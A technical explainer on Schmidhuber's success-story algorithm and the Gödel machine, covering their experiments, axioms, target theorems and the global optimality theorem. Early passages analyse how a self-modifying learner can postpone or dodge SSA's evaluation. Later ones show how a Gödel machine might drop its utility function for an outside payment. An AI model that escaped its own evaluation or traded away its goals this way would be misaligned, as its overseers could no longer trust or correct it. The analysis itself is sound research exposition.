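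A long delay can also lower the average that later changes have to beat. Suppose the lever learner earns 0.24 per step for 1,000 steps, then makes a change that cuts this to 0.04 and postpones the next SSA call for another 1,000 steps. SSA undoes the change, but the learner's average over all 2,000 steps is now 0.14. If its next change brings 0.20 per step, that change passes, even though the policy SSA had just restored earned 0.24 before the delay.

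Whether a policy can avoid the test altogether depends on what triggers it. In the 1994 version, tests resume as soon as the learner executes EndSelfMod, with or without reward, so the floor on instruction probabilities keeps the expected delay finite. In the 1997 version with IncProb, the countdown also requires non-zero rewards, which the floor cannot guarantee.

If a change leads an agent into a part of the world with no reward and no way out, SSA never runs again. SSC is not violated, because it refers to the last SSA call, when it was met. Undoing the change might not help anyway, as the agent would still be stuck.

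The more troubling case is when reward is still available and the old policy would have found it. If the new policy has lowered the probability of five necessary choices to the minimum of 0.001 each, the chance of making all five is $10^{-15}$ per attempt. The expected wait is finite but far longer than any of the learners' lifetimes.

A programmer can close this escape route by changing what triggers SSA. SSA could run after a fixed number of steps, or the learner could receive a small penalty at regular intervals, since penalties count as non-zero rewards. In the 1997 version with Levin search, SSA runs at the end of each search, and a limit on the search phases ensures that every search ends. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* uses mazes in which an agent can go thousands of steps without reward, so the instruction that ends a series of changes also starts the evaluation.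 A change followed by no reward then fails at the next evaluation, even if the learner had earned nothing before it, because a tie is not enough to pass.

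## What the success-story algorithm achieved in experiments

The success-story criterion holds whether or not SSA helps the learner, so only experiments can show that SSA helps. The most direct test is to compare the same learner on the same tasks with and without SSA. Schmidhuber and colleagues report this comparison for only one task, a maze with seven goals. Their other experiments show what self-modifying policies can learn with SSA running, but not how much SSA contributed.

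### Adaptive Levin search

In the maze experiments, the learner uses Levin search to look for a program that walks an agent from the start to a goal. Eight of the nine instructions make the agent walk forward until it meets a wall or an opening on one side, after which it may turn. The ninth, *Jump*, sends the program to a given line a given number of times, so a few lines can produce a long walk. The agent doesn't know its position and can sense only whether the way is free ahead, to the left and to the right. If it hits a wall, the program ends and the agent returns to the start.

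Plain Levin search, without adaptation or SSA, does well on some mazes. In one with 952 free squares, it found a shortest path of 127 steps after about 97 million steps of trying programs. The successful program has four lines and makes the agent walk to the fifth opening on its left and turn left, six times in a row. A random search and two versions of Q-learning with limited inputs all failed to solve the maze within a billion steps, in five runs. But none of them had the Jump instruction, so they couldn't use the repetition that makes the program short. A Q-learner that could see its exact position needed only about 695,000 steps on average.

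Plain Levin search gives programs the same probabilities at the start of every task, so it doesn't get faster with experience. Adaptive Levin search changes the probabilities after each success. If an instruction in the winning program had probability $p$ at its position, its new probability is $p + \gamma(1-p)$, where $\gamma$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The probabilities of all other instructions at that position are multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The same rule applies to the parameters of Jump.

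At a learning rate of 0.2, one success with a four-line program makes that program about 46 times as likely. A program that differs in all four instructions becomes 2.4 times less likely, or 10,000 times less likely at a learning rate of 0.9. Levin search takes time inversely proportional to a program's probability, so a high learning rate can make the next task practically unsolvable if its solution uses different instructions.

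In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, Schmidhuber later took another approach to sequences of tasks. The learner keeps its solutions to earlier tasks in memory that it cannot modify. The beginning of a candidate program can reuse these solutions and change the probabilities for the rest of the program.

### The maze with seven goals

The seven goals lie at increasing distances from the start of a 23 by 23 maze. The experiment has 40 rounds, called epochs. In each of the first ten, the learner must find goals 1 to 4 in order. Goal 5 is added in epoch 11, goal 6 in epoch 21 and goal 7 in epoch 31. For each goal it finds, the learner receives a reward of 1 divided by the length of the path, then adjusts its probabilities.

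In one version of the experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues reset all probabilities to their starting values whenever the set of goals changed. In the other, the learner kept what it had learned. The table gives the number of steps, in thousands, that each learner needed in the first epoch with a new set of goals. The speed-ups show how many more steps the learner without SSA needed.

| Learner | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 |
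|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive, with resets | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| Adaptive with SSA, with resets | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| *Speed-up from SSA* | 6% | 61% | 67% | 60% |
| Adaptive, no resets | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| Adaptive with SSA, no resets | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |
| *Speed-up from SSA* | 13% | 41% | 126% | 26% |

The text of the 1997 paper gives the speed-up without resets as 13 to 26 percent, but the step counts imply 13 to 126 percent, so the "26" is probably a misprint.

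Over all 40 epochs, SSA cut the total from 1.67 million steps to 1.05 million when the learner was reset at each change of goals, and from 1.82 million to 873,000 when it kept its knowledge. Keeping knowledge therefore improved the overall result only with SSA. This is the paper's best evidence that SSA serves its intended purpose of keeping what helps with later tasks and removing what gets in the way.

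With resets, almost all of the steps SSA saved were in the four epochs in which a new set of goals first appeared. Without resets, about two thirds of the saving came from the other 36 epochs. The learner without SSA took 840,000 steps in those epochs and the learner with SSA took 202,000, although the learner without SSA had already found every goal at least once. Resets still gave the best final performance. In the last epochs of the four goal sets, the learner with SSA needed 6,230 steps in total with resets and 9,920 without. Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute the slower performance without resets to "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions.

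Adaptation saved far more steps than SSA did. Plain Levin search would need about 394 million steps for the 40 epochs, because it starts from scratch each time. Adaptive Levin search reduced this by a factor of more than 200, and SSA reduced that by a further factor of 1.6 or 2.1.

These totals all use the best learning rate for each learner, which Schmidhuber and colleagues chose by trying every rate from 0.01 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 on the same sequence of tasks. They also added a little random noise for the learner with SSA, because noise helped that learner and hurt the one without SSA. They don't say how many runs each number is based on or how much the runs varied, so the smallest speed-ups, 6 and 13 percent, could easily be chance. A halving of the total is less likely to be chance, but the published numbers aren't enough to rule it out.

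The result for the other learning rates may matter more. With SSA, the learner solved all tasks at every rate. Without SSA or resets, it succeeded only at small rates and failed on many goals at large ones. A learner with a single life can't try 95 learning rates first, so this robustness would be useful in practice. However, the time limit was generous, since Schmidhuber and colleagues count anything up to 100 million steps as acceptable, more than 100 times the best total.

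SSA kept only a small part of what the learner changed. With resets, the stack held 61 saved probability distributions at the end, compared with 377 without SSA. Without resets, it held 63, compared with 996 without SSA. The learner adjusted its probabilities 220 times over the 40 epochs, so 996 entries is about 4.5 per adjustment, and 63 entries is roughly 14 surviving adjustments. If the adjustments had no effect, about five of the 220 would survive by luck. This comparison is rough because the goals always came in the same order, from easy to hard, but it suggests that SSA kept more than lucky changes.

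### How SSA undid a solution that was too specific

The largest speed-up came when goal 6 joined the set, and Schmidhuber and colleagues traced the reason. The simplest program for reaching goal 5 is:

1. Walk until blocked, then turn left.
2. Jump to line 1, eleven times.
3. Walk until blocked, then turn right.
4. Walk until blocked, then turn right.

The best program for goal 6 has the same first three lines, but its fourth line is "jump to line 3, three times". To get from one program to the other, the search has to find the right instruction, target line and number of repeats for line 4.

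Goal 5 has another solution, in which line 4 is "jump to line 3, once". This repeats line 3 and so produces the same walk. From there, the learner would only have to change the number of repeats from one to three. But Levin search tends to find the simpler program first, and each success with that program makes a Jump in line 4 less likely. At a learning rate of 0.2, ten successes would cut the probability of that Jump to about a tenth of its previous value.

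The learner then spent a long time looking for goal 6 without finding it. Its reward rate fell, and SSA undid recent adjustments until the success-story criterion held again. This made Jump more likely and shortened the search. SSA cannot recognize that a solution is too specific. It undid these adjustments because they were the newest, and in this case they were also harmful.

### Learning to compute a function

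In the function-learning experiment, the self-modifying policy uses seven instructions, one of which, IncProb, changes the policy. At the start of each trial, the environment writes random numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ into three memory cells. The learner receives a reward of 1, and the trial ends, when a certain other cell holds the value of the target function to within 0.0001. The target function is first $x+y$, then $x+y-z$, and then the square, fourth power and eighth power of $x+y-z$.

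The tasks change gradually. At first, every trial uses the easiest function. Whenever the rate of reward has risen enough over the last two trials, the chance that a trial uses the next function rises by one percentage point. Once the learner sees only that function, the process repeats with the one after it.

After about 100 million trials, or 940 million instruction cycles, the learner could compute the eighth power almost perfectly. Its most probable program subtracts $y$ from $z$, subtracts the result from $x$, squares three times and jumps back to the start. A single pass using the final probabilities produces all five arithmetic instructions correctly about 73 percent of the time.

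Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about $10^{17}$ trials, which makes their learner a billion times faster. The estimate is close to $7^{20}$, the number of ways to make 20 choices from seven options. It assumes that random search gets no help from easier functions, whereas the learner had four to practise on. The comparison therefore measures the combined benefit of SSA and a well-chosen series of tasks. The paper does not include a learner with the same tasks and no SSA, which would have separated the two benefits.

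At the end, about 200 of the roughly 500,000 probability changes the learner had made were still on the stack. That many could have survived by chance, depending on how many changes went into each block, which the paper does not report. If every change had been tested alone, about 13 useless ones would have survived on average. With blocks of 20 changes, the average would have been close to 200. The working program is therefore better evidence of learning than the size of the stack.

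Schmidhuber and colleagues also plot how often the learner used IncProb. The frequency rose sharply soon after the start and fell near the end, which they attribute to the learner finding that little was left to learn. A simpler explanation for the fall is that the final program occupies the first 21 program cells and then jumps back to the first one, so the pointer seldom reaches any other cell. Once those 21 cells almost always produce arithmetic instructions, IncProb becomes rare whether or not the learner has learned anything about learning.

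### Agents that learn alongside each other

In the other 1997 experiments, the tasks change because several agents are learning at once. Two agents share a world of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles. The first has to find a key and use it to open a door for the second. The second then has to go through, find another key and open another door, which clears the way to the goal. Each agent can see at most 50 pixels ahead. Neither gets a reward until one of them touches the goal, when that agent receives 5 and the other 3.

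At first the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Within 130,000 trials, the average trial became 60 times shorter, falling to about 5,000 cycles (mean of four simulations). Several variants of Q-learning could not solve the task. The result shows that the method can handle long chains of actions with reward only at the end, but the experiment again did not test a version without SSA.

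In the pursuit game, each of three agents hunts one of the others and is hunted by the third. An agent gets a reward of 1 when it catches its prey and loses 1 when it is caught. Schmidhuber and colleagues report that each agent collected much negative reward but lost less and less over time. All three agents' stacks tended to grow, which the researchers take as a sign of improving strategies.

The growing stacks are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. Under these rules, the three agents' rewards always add up to zero, so their reward rates can't all rise over the same period. Yet all three agents can still have surviving changes on their stacks. Suppose each agent has one period of losses, at a different time from the others, and all three end with a total reward of zero. Each can then keep a tag from the end of its losing period, because it has collected reward faster since then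 than over its whole life. The agents may well have become better at hunting and escaping, but a game against a fixed opponent would be a better test.

### A comparison with deep reinforcement learning

The University of Southampton manuscript *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* compares self-modifying policies with the deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN), a 2015 method that combines deep Q-learning with a network with memory. The experiments use ten easy and ten difficult mazes on a 13 by 13 grid, with two runs per maze. After reaching the goal, the agent restarts from either a fixed or a random place. The learners run for 5 million steps in the easy mazes and 80 million in the difficult ones.

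The table gives the average reward rate over the whole life, as a share of the best possible rate. All the self-modifying policies use SSA.

| Learner | Easy, fixed start | Easy, random start | Difficult, fixed start | Difficult, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Self-modifying policy | 0.313 | 0.284 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Self-modifying policy with a small network | 0.325 | 0.308 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
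| DRQN | 0.615 | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.295 |
| Self-modifying policy with DRQN | 0.592 | 0.542 | 0.310 | 0.361 |

By itself, the traditional self-modifying policy clearly did worse than DRQN. In the difficult mazes, it collected only about twice as much reward as random moves, while DRQN collected 13 to 14 times as much as the policy, using settings taken almost unchanged from earlier work on other tasks.

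The combined learner did about as well as DRQN. Its lead in the difficult mazes was not statistically significant, even with random starts. It got stuck less often in those mazes. DRQN earned no reward in 20 to 24 percent of the 10,000-step stretches, compared with 3 to 5 percent for the combined learner, but this difference was significant only with random starts.

The manuscript attributes the difference to how the combined learner uses its network. One instruction gives DRQN control until the agent reaches a certain situation or runs out of time. During the early and middle parts of its life, the learner relied on the network for 70 to 90 percent of its moves near the goal, where the network was usually right, but for only 20 to 60 percent in misleading corridors, where it was often wrong. The experiments don't show whether SSA was necessary for this, because none tested a self-modifying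 policy without it. They also provide little evidence about deep reinforcement learning since 2015.

Another problem with counting surviving changes is that the count includes recent changes that SSA has tested only a few times. In the Southampton runs, the number of survivors therefore rises sharply for changes made just before the end of a learner's life. The stack sizes from 1997 probably also include some barely tested changes.

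### A small reimplementation from 2026

In May 2026, agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote a new version of the maze experiment, directed by Yad Konrad. cybertronai's *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026) includes it among 58 small reimplementations of experiments from Schmidhuber's papers. The code and its results are described in cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*.

The new version is much simpler than the original. The agent starts in the centre of a 5 by 5 maze and has four tasks, each with the goal in a different corner. It learns with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely if high reward followed them, rather than by searching for programs. It updates its policy after every five attempts, and each update counts as one policy change. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal in the last 40 of its 200 attempts at each task, averaged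 over ten runs.

| Task | With SSA | Without SSA | Fresh start for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

On average, the agent with SSA did better than the one without it, and cybertronai lists the 1997 result as reproduced. But an agent that forgot everything before each task did best. In the original maze, the learner with SSA was faster overall when it kept its knowledge, and the new version does not reproduce that. Each task in the new version is easy to learn from scratch, so earlier experience helps little. cybertronai suggests that a larger maze would favour SSA but has not tested this.

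A single run of the third task can also be misleading. In the run that cybertronai presents first, the agent with SSA reached the goal in every one of the last 40 attempts, and the agent without SSA never did. Over ten runs, the agent with SSA did slightly worse than the agent without it.

The reimplementation also needed a rule, not in the original SSA, that a change must be at least 200 steps old before SSA can test it. Without this rule, the first few attempts at each new task emptied the stack, because the reward rate dropped as soon as the goal moved.

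## How the Gödel machine decides on a rewrite

A Gödel machine's initial program, $p(1)$, consists of a proof searcher and a solver, $e(1)$, which interacts with the environment and collects reward. The 1 stands for the first time step. The solver can be any existing method, even a poor one. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* gives Q-learning as an example.

Bas Steunebrink, who was working in Schmidhuber's group at the time, adds a third part in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*). This part is a scheduler that divides computing time between the other two, and the machine can rewrite it too.

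The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, one at a time. A proof technique can write a candidate rewrite, called switchprog, and a proof about what will happen if the machine runs it. According to *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), a proof technique can read all of memory, including the searcher's code, but it can write only to a scratch area, the proof and switchprog. Once a switchprog has passed the test and runs, it can overwrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the latest inputs. Rewards arrive as inputs, so a rewrite can't produce reward just by writing a number into memory.

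### Expected remaining reward

The searcher needs an exact definition of "useful". The usual one is the utility function

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine's entire memory, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at cycle $\tau$, and $T$ is the last cycle of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ averages over all possible futures, weighted by their probability under a distribution $\mu$. The sum starts at the current cycle, so the utility is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

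Unlike the reward rate in the success-story algorithm, this quantity needs no starting point in the past. But the machine can't measure it in advance, so it has to derive what it can from the axioms.

Time spent computing counts, as it does with the reward rate. If the machine's actions affect how long it lives, the utility also reflects that. Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot that has to look for fuel because it dies when its tank is empty. Designers can also choose a different utility function, such as reward in the worst case, as long as they can write it down formally.

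### Six kinds of axiom

The initial software contains six kinds of axiom. The examples for hardware, reward and initial state are simplified versions of Schmidhuber's.

| Kind | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How memory changes from one cycle to the next | If no jump is due, the instruction pointer goes up by 1. |
| Reward | Rewards and costs | Whenever two particular input bits are both 1, total reward rises by 3. |
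| Environment | How the world may respond to the machine's outputs | The right lever pays out on a pull with probability 0.5. |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of bit strings | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at cycle 1 | Bits 7 to 9 held 010 at cycle 1. |
| Utility | The goal | Utility is expected remaining reward. |

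The instruction pointer is a number that gives the location of the next instruction. With the hardware and initial-state axioms, a proof can follow the machine's own program, including the proof searcher, step by step.

Designers have the most choice in the environment axioms. These can range from specifying every response of the world in advance to stating only that some computable probability distribution generates the inputs. Weaker assumptions are more likely to be true of the world, but they allow fewer proofs.

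But a proof doesn't always need exact probabilities. Suppose the lever learner's axioms state only that the right lever's chance of giving a reward is at least 0.1 higher than the left lever's. Raising the probability of choosing the right lever by 0.1 then adds at least 0.01 to the expected reward of each step, or about 50 over the remaining 5,000 steps. A rewrite that takes 10 steps can lose at most 10 in reward, because a pull never yields more than 1. The learner can therefore prove that the rewrite is useful for every pair of probabilities the axioms allow.

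### How a program can contain its own description

The axioms describe the initial software and are also part of it. At first sight this looks impossible, because the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. Schmidhuber answers that a program may include a routine that prints the whole program. An English sentence can do something similar:

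> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes down the whole sentence, including the quotation marks. The quoted text is only half of the sentence, but the instruction uses it twice, first as an instruction and then as a quotation.

A Gödel machine can store a description of most of its code once, as data, next to a short routine that uses it to reconstruct the full contents of memory. If a proof requires the value of bit 5,000 at cycle 1, the routine computes the value and supplies the matching axiom. The description stays finite because the routine generates the part it leaves out.

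The general result behind this is the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the theorem as a standard tool for building programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions.

### How a proof technique writes a proof

A proof technique can do ordinary calculations in its scratch area. To work on a proof or a rewrite, it has six special instructions:

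- *get-axiom(n)* adds axiom number $n$ to the proof.
- *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies inference rule $k$ to theorems $m$ and $n$ of the proof and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit, the searcher stops the proof technique.
- *delete-theorem(m)* removes theorem $m$ to free memory. Later steps can no longer use it.
- *set-switchprog(m, n)* copies bits $m$ to $n$ of the scratch area into switchprog.
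- *state2theorem(m, n)* turns the present contents of bits $m$ to $n$ of memory into a theorem.
- *check()* tests whether the last theorem justifies running switchprog and, if so, runs it.

Suppose inference rule 1 is modus ponens, and axiom 12 states that whenever bits 6 to 9 hold 1001, bit 10 holds 1 in the next cycle. A proof technique could then write this short proof:

1. *state2theorem(6, 9)* adds "bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at cycle 7,775,555".
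2. *get-axiom(12)* adds the axiom about bit 10.
3. *apply-rule(1, 2, 1)* adds "bit 10 held 1 at cycle 7,775,556".

The instructions in a proof technique can add only axioms, observations and consequences of earlier lines to a proof, so the machine doesn't need a separate program to check finished proofs. A proof technique can be far shorter than the proof it produces, since a loop of a few instructions can add thousands of lines.

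### How observations become theorems

Without *state2theorem*, every proof would have to start from the axioms alone, and the machine could not use anything it had learned from its inputs. Suppose the lever learner's axioms make it equally likely that the right lever gives a reward with probability 0.5 and the left with 0.1, or the other way round. At first, each lever has an expected reward of 0.30 per pull. The learner then pulls the right lever once and gets a reward. With this observation as a theorem, the probability axioms imply that the right lever is the better one with probability 5/6. Its expected reward rises to 0.43, and the left lever's falls to 0.17.

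*state2theorem* also saves work when the machine needs the result of its own computation. A proof could derive a subroutine's output from the code and the hardware axioms, but running the subroutine and reading the result is sometimes faster.

Reading memory takes time, and its contents may change in the meantime. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls *state2theorem* for bits 6 to 9 at cycle 7,770,000 and gets a theorem about those bits at cycle 7,775,555. The instruction needs the intervening 5,555 cycles to check that it can read the bits safely and to read the clock.

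Some parts of memory can't be read this way. The instruction pointer changes with every instruction, including those that would read it, and an instruction's temporary variables pose the same problem. Steunebrink makes the related point in the interview with MIRI that automated reasoning methods commonly assume the data stay fixed during reasoning. That assumption fails if the data include the reasoner's own running state.

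*state2theorem* first checks whether the requested bits could change while it reads them, and if so, it adds nothing to the proof. The hardware can help by regularly storing copies of fast-changing values. The machine can sometimes also deduce a value that it cannot read, for example by following the code to find where the instruction pointer was at a certain cycle.

Observations can also lead to contradictions if the axioms are wrong about the hardware. Suppose the axioms imply that a certain bit is 0 at some cycle, but a fault has flipped it to 1. If the machine reads the bit and also derives its value, it has two contradictory theorems and can then prove anything, including a target theorem for a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic machine should treat theorems as true only with a certain probability.

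### The target theorem

Before the machine runs a switchprog, it needs a proof of the following statement for some cycle $t_1$:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big].$$

The switchbit is a single bit that starts at 0. The notation $s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1)$ means the machine's state at cycle $t_1$, but with the switchbit set to 1, whatever its actual value. The left side is the utility of running switchprog at $t_1$, and the right side is the utility of continuing with the present software, which will keep searching for other rewrites.

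The machine's code has to read the switchbit and run switchprog only if the bit is 1. Schmidhuber doesn't spell out this step, but without it the bit wouldn't affect the future and the two sides would be equal.

The contents of switchprog are part of the state $s(t_1)$ and don't appear in the formula, so the proof has to establish which program will be there at cycle $t_1$. All target theorems are the same string of symbols except for the number $t_1$, and *check()* can recognize one by simple comparison.

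The proof needs a date because the machine keeps running while it writes and checks the proof. A rewrite that would help at cycle 9,000 may be useless at cycle 10,000. When a proof technique calls *check()*, the instruction goes through these steps:

1. It tests whether the last theorem in the proof is a target theorem.
2. It tests whether there is still time to set the switchbit before cycle $t_1$. If not, it stops.
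3. It sets the switchbit to 1.
4. It waits until the clock has passed $t_1$.
5. It hands control to switchprog.

Suppose $t_1$ is 10,000 and *check()* needs 40 cycles for the first three steps. A call at cycle 9,900 succeeds, but a call at cycle 9,980 is too late, even if the theorem is true, and the machine needs a new proof with a later $t_1$. A proof technique can avoid this by choosing a $t_1$ far in the future, but the machine then has to wait. The target theorem doesn't count reward lost during this wait, because both sides measure reward only from $t_1$ onwards.

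In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber describes the theorem more loosely, as showing that the rewrite will bring more reward per time than before. The formula instead compares two possible futures, both starting at $t_1$, and doesn't refer to the reward rate before the rewrite. If rewards are about to fall whatever the machine does, a rewrite that slows the fall can still pass.

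*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also distinguishes the Gödel machine from agents that act only after proving that an action meets a fixed condition. The Gödel machine proves which of two actions has the higher expected utility. It need not prove that the outcome will be good, so it can still choose the less bad of two bad futures.

A relaxed version of the target theorem replaces $>$ with $\geq$. The machine then makes a rewrite as soon as it has proved that the change won't make things worse. Proofs may be easier to find, but the machine can also make rewrites that do nothing useful.

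### An example with numbers

Schmidhuber gives an example where a short proof should be enough to justify a rewrite. The machine's first solver is AIXI(t,l), a very general method by Marcus Hutter that must complete a long set-up phase before it acts. The environment, however, gives the highest possible reward for simply pressing a lever repeatedly, so a short proof can show that it is useful to interrupt the set-up phase and start pressing.

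Suppose the machine lives for $10^7$ cycles and can receive a reward of at most 1 per cycle. Its solver receives nothing until cycle $10^6$ and then 1 per cycle. A million cycles is very short for the set-up phase of AIXI(t,l), which examines all proofs up to a chosen length $L$ in time proportional to $L \cdot 2^L$. If the set-up took exactly $L \cdot 2^L$ cycles, a million cycles would be enough only for proofs of up to about 16 bits.

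A proof technique now proposes a switchprog for $t_1 = 10^4$. It would take 100 cycles to replace the solver with a program that presses the lever, and the machine would earn 1 per cycle from then on. The utility of switching is

$$10^7 - 10^4 - 100 = 9{,}989{,}900.$$

If the machine doesn't switch and never finds another rewrite, it earns

$$10^7 - 10^6 = 9{,}000{,}000.$$

Switching brings 989,900 more, but this doesn't prove the target theorem. The unmodified machine would keep searching and might soon find something better. Suppose it would find, 50 cycles later, a switchprog that needs only 20 cycles before the lever-pressing starts. The machine would then earn from cycle 10,070 and collect 9,989,930, which is 30 more than by switching now. In that case the target theorem is false, so sound axioms can't prove it.

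The proof must therefore also show that no other rewrite could take effect within 100 cycles. If there were a tie at exactly 100 cycles, only the relaxed version of the theorem would hold.

One way to show this is to use the searcher's own speed. Suppose the current proof technique ends after calling *check()*, so the searcher has to start the next one with an empty proof. If the hardware axioms imply that any proof technique needs at least 500 cycles to write a target theorem, get it through *check()* and start the lever-pressing, the machine can earn at most 9,989,500 without switching now. This is 400 less than with switching, which completes the proof.

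The proof needed to show only that the machine would earn less than 9,989,900 without switching. Schmidhuber notes that a proof technique only has to show which utility is higher and doesn't have to compute either one. He expects this to be easy for some rewrites, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the searcher and takes very little time compared with the machine's lifetime.

The example also suggests that rewrites are hard to justify when they take a long time to earn reward. If switchprog took 50,000 cycles to earn anything, the proof would have to rule out better rewrites over all that time. A limit based on the searcher's minimum speed would no longer be enough, because the searcher could try many proof techniques in 50,000 cycles. The proof would need to cover what these techniques could find, and simulating the searcher in detail may take as long as running it.

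The limit of 1 per cycle also matters, because without it the searcher might later find a way to earn 2 per cycle, and a switchprog that deleted the searcher would lose this chance. A switchprog can avoid this loss by leaving the searcher in place. Suppose the unmodified machine would find the better program and start earning 2 per cycle at cycle 15,000, and switching now would delay this by 100 cycles. The machine would lose 200 through the delay but gain 5,000 by pressing the lever from cycle 10,100 to cycle 15,100, so switching would still be better by 4,800.

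The right side of the target theorem thus covers every rewrite the unmodified machine might later make. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem depends on this.

### What a rewrite may change

The smallest rewrites change only how the machine divides its time between solver and searcher, while others replace the solver. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might add experiments to the solver, because an experiment can have high expected utility even if its result later gives the machine no reason to change what it was doing.

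For example, suppose the lever learner with two equally likely possibilities has a solver that always pulls the left lever, for an expected reward of 0.30 per pull. A new solver could pull the right lever once, stay with it if that pull gives a reward, and otherwise return to the left lever for good. The expected reward is still 0.30 for the first pull but rises to 0.38 for each later pull. The rewrite is therefore provably useful when it is made, even though in seven cases out of ten the test pull gives no reward and the learner returns to its old behaviour.

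A limited rewrite is often easier to justify than a complete one. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to find the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is at least as good as staying, and it can decide the details later. This example uses the relaxed target theorem.

The machine can also rewrite the searcher. Schmidhuber expects these rewrites mostly to speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it tries proof techniques. But if the best behaviour is to repeat one simple action forever, as quickly as possible, the machine may delete the searcher. It then can't make any further proof-based rewrites, so it must first prove that giving them up is worthwhile.

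The Gödel machine can also change its axioms, for example by adding a theorem it has already derived. This doesn't make any new statement provable, but it shortens later proofs that use the theorem. A rewrite can also lead the machine to build new hardware. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year life spends 10 years building a faster computer. If it earns no reward during that time, the new computer has to raise its yearly reward by more than a ninth to make up for the loss.

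Schmidhuber says the machine can change its utility function only if it proves the change useful according to the present one. This prevents it from switching to a function that assigns enormous rewards for doing nothing. The switch would not in itself increase the rewards measured by the present function, and a machine that acted on the new function would probably earn less of them. An acceptable change might be a simpler formula that always ranks the machine's options in the same order and so makes proofs shorter.

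This rule protects the rewards that the present utility function counts, but not always the function itself. Suppose the machine expects another 500 units of reward, and someone will give it 1,000 units for adopting a new utility function under which it will do nothing for the rest of its life. If the machine can prove this and has no better option, replacing the present function is the best choice as measured by that function.

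A designer can prevent such changes by making the utility function read-only. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which reconstructs the Gödel machine using Kleene's theorem, does this for both the utility function and the axioms. The machine then can't adopt a worse goal, but it also can't simplify the function or correct its designers' mistakes in it.

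## What the global optimality theorem proves, and on what conditions

Schmidhuber's main result about the Gödel machine, Theorem 4.1 of his report, applies to every rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem. If designers can formalize the utility function and the axioms are consistent, then running the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

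The proof is short:

1. At cycle $t_1$ the machine can either run switchprog or keep its software and go on searching.
2. If it goes on searching, it may find and run other switchprogs later. The utility of not switching already includes whatever reward these would bring.
3. The machine has proved that switching has the higher utility. If waiting for a later switchprog were better, consistent axioms would not have allowed this proof.

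The first two steps only spell out what the target theorem means, so the conclusion of Theorem 4.1 restates the target theorem. The substantive step is step 3, which infers that the target theorem is true from the fact that the machine has proved it.

### Better than waiting

"Globally optimal" here means optimal compared with what the machine's own searcher would go on to find, not with all possible programs. Suppose the lever learner has 5,000 steps left and its solver earns 0.24 per step. Program A earns 0.30 per step and has no proof searcher, so the machine could never improve on it. Program B earns 0.50 per step. The table ignores the time a rewrite takes.

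| What the searcher would find | Utility of waiting | Utility of switching to A |
|---|---|---|
| B, after 100 steps | 24 + 2,450 = 2,474 | 1,500 |
| nothing | 1,200 | 1,500 |

The target theorem for A is false with the good searcher, so sound axioms can't prove it. With the bad searcher it is true, and switching to A is globally optimal in the sense of Theorem 4.1. The machine then earns 0.30 per step for the rest of its life, although B would earn far more. A worse searcher lowers the value of waiting, so more rewrites count as globally optimal.

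The summary at the start of Schmidhuber's report includes the claim "no local maxima", but most people would call program A a local maximum. Later in the report, Schmidhuber more carefully describes the chosen rewrite as the best one relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching for proofs. In that sense the machine isn't greedy, because it won't take a small gain now if it can determine that doing so would rule out a larger one later.

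### When the machine proves nothing

Theorem 4.1 applies only to rewrites that the machine makes. If the machine never proves a target theorem, Theorem 4.1 still holds but implies nothing, just as the success-story criterion holds for an empty stack. The machine then runs its initial solver for its whole life and spends part of its computing time on a search that never produces a rewrite. If the search takes every second cycle and the lever learner can pull a lever only in the others, the learner earns about 1,200 in 10,000 cycles instead of 2,400.

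Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine will never prove a target theorem. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss improvements that a longer search would have proved. He replies that usually nobody knows in advance whether a given solver has a provable improvement, and that the machine can look for one without human researchers. That is a fair description, but a million cycles without a proof don't show whether a longer search would have found one.

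### Consistent axioms can be false

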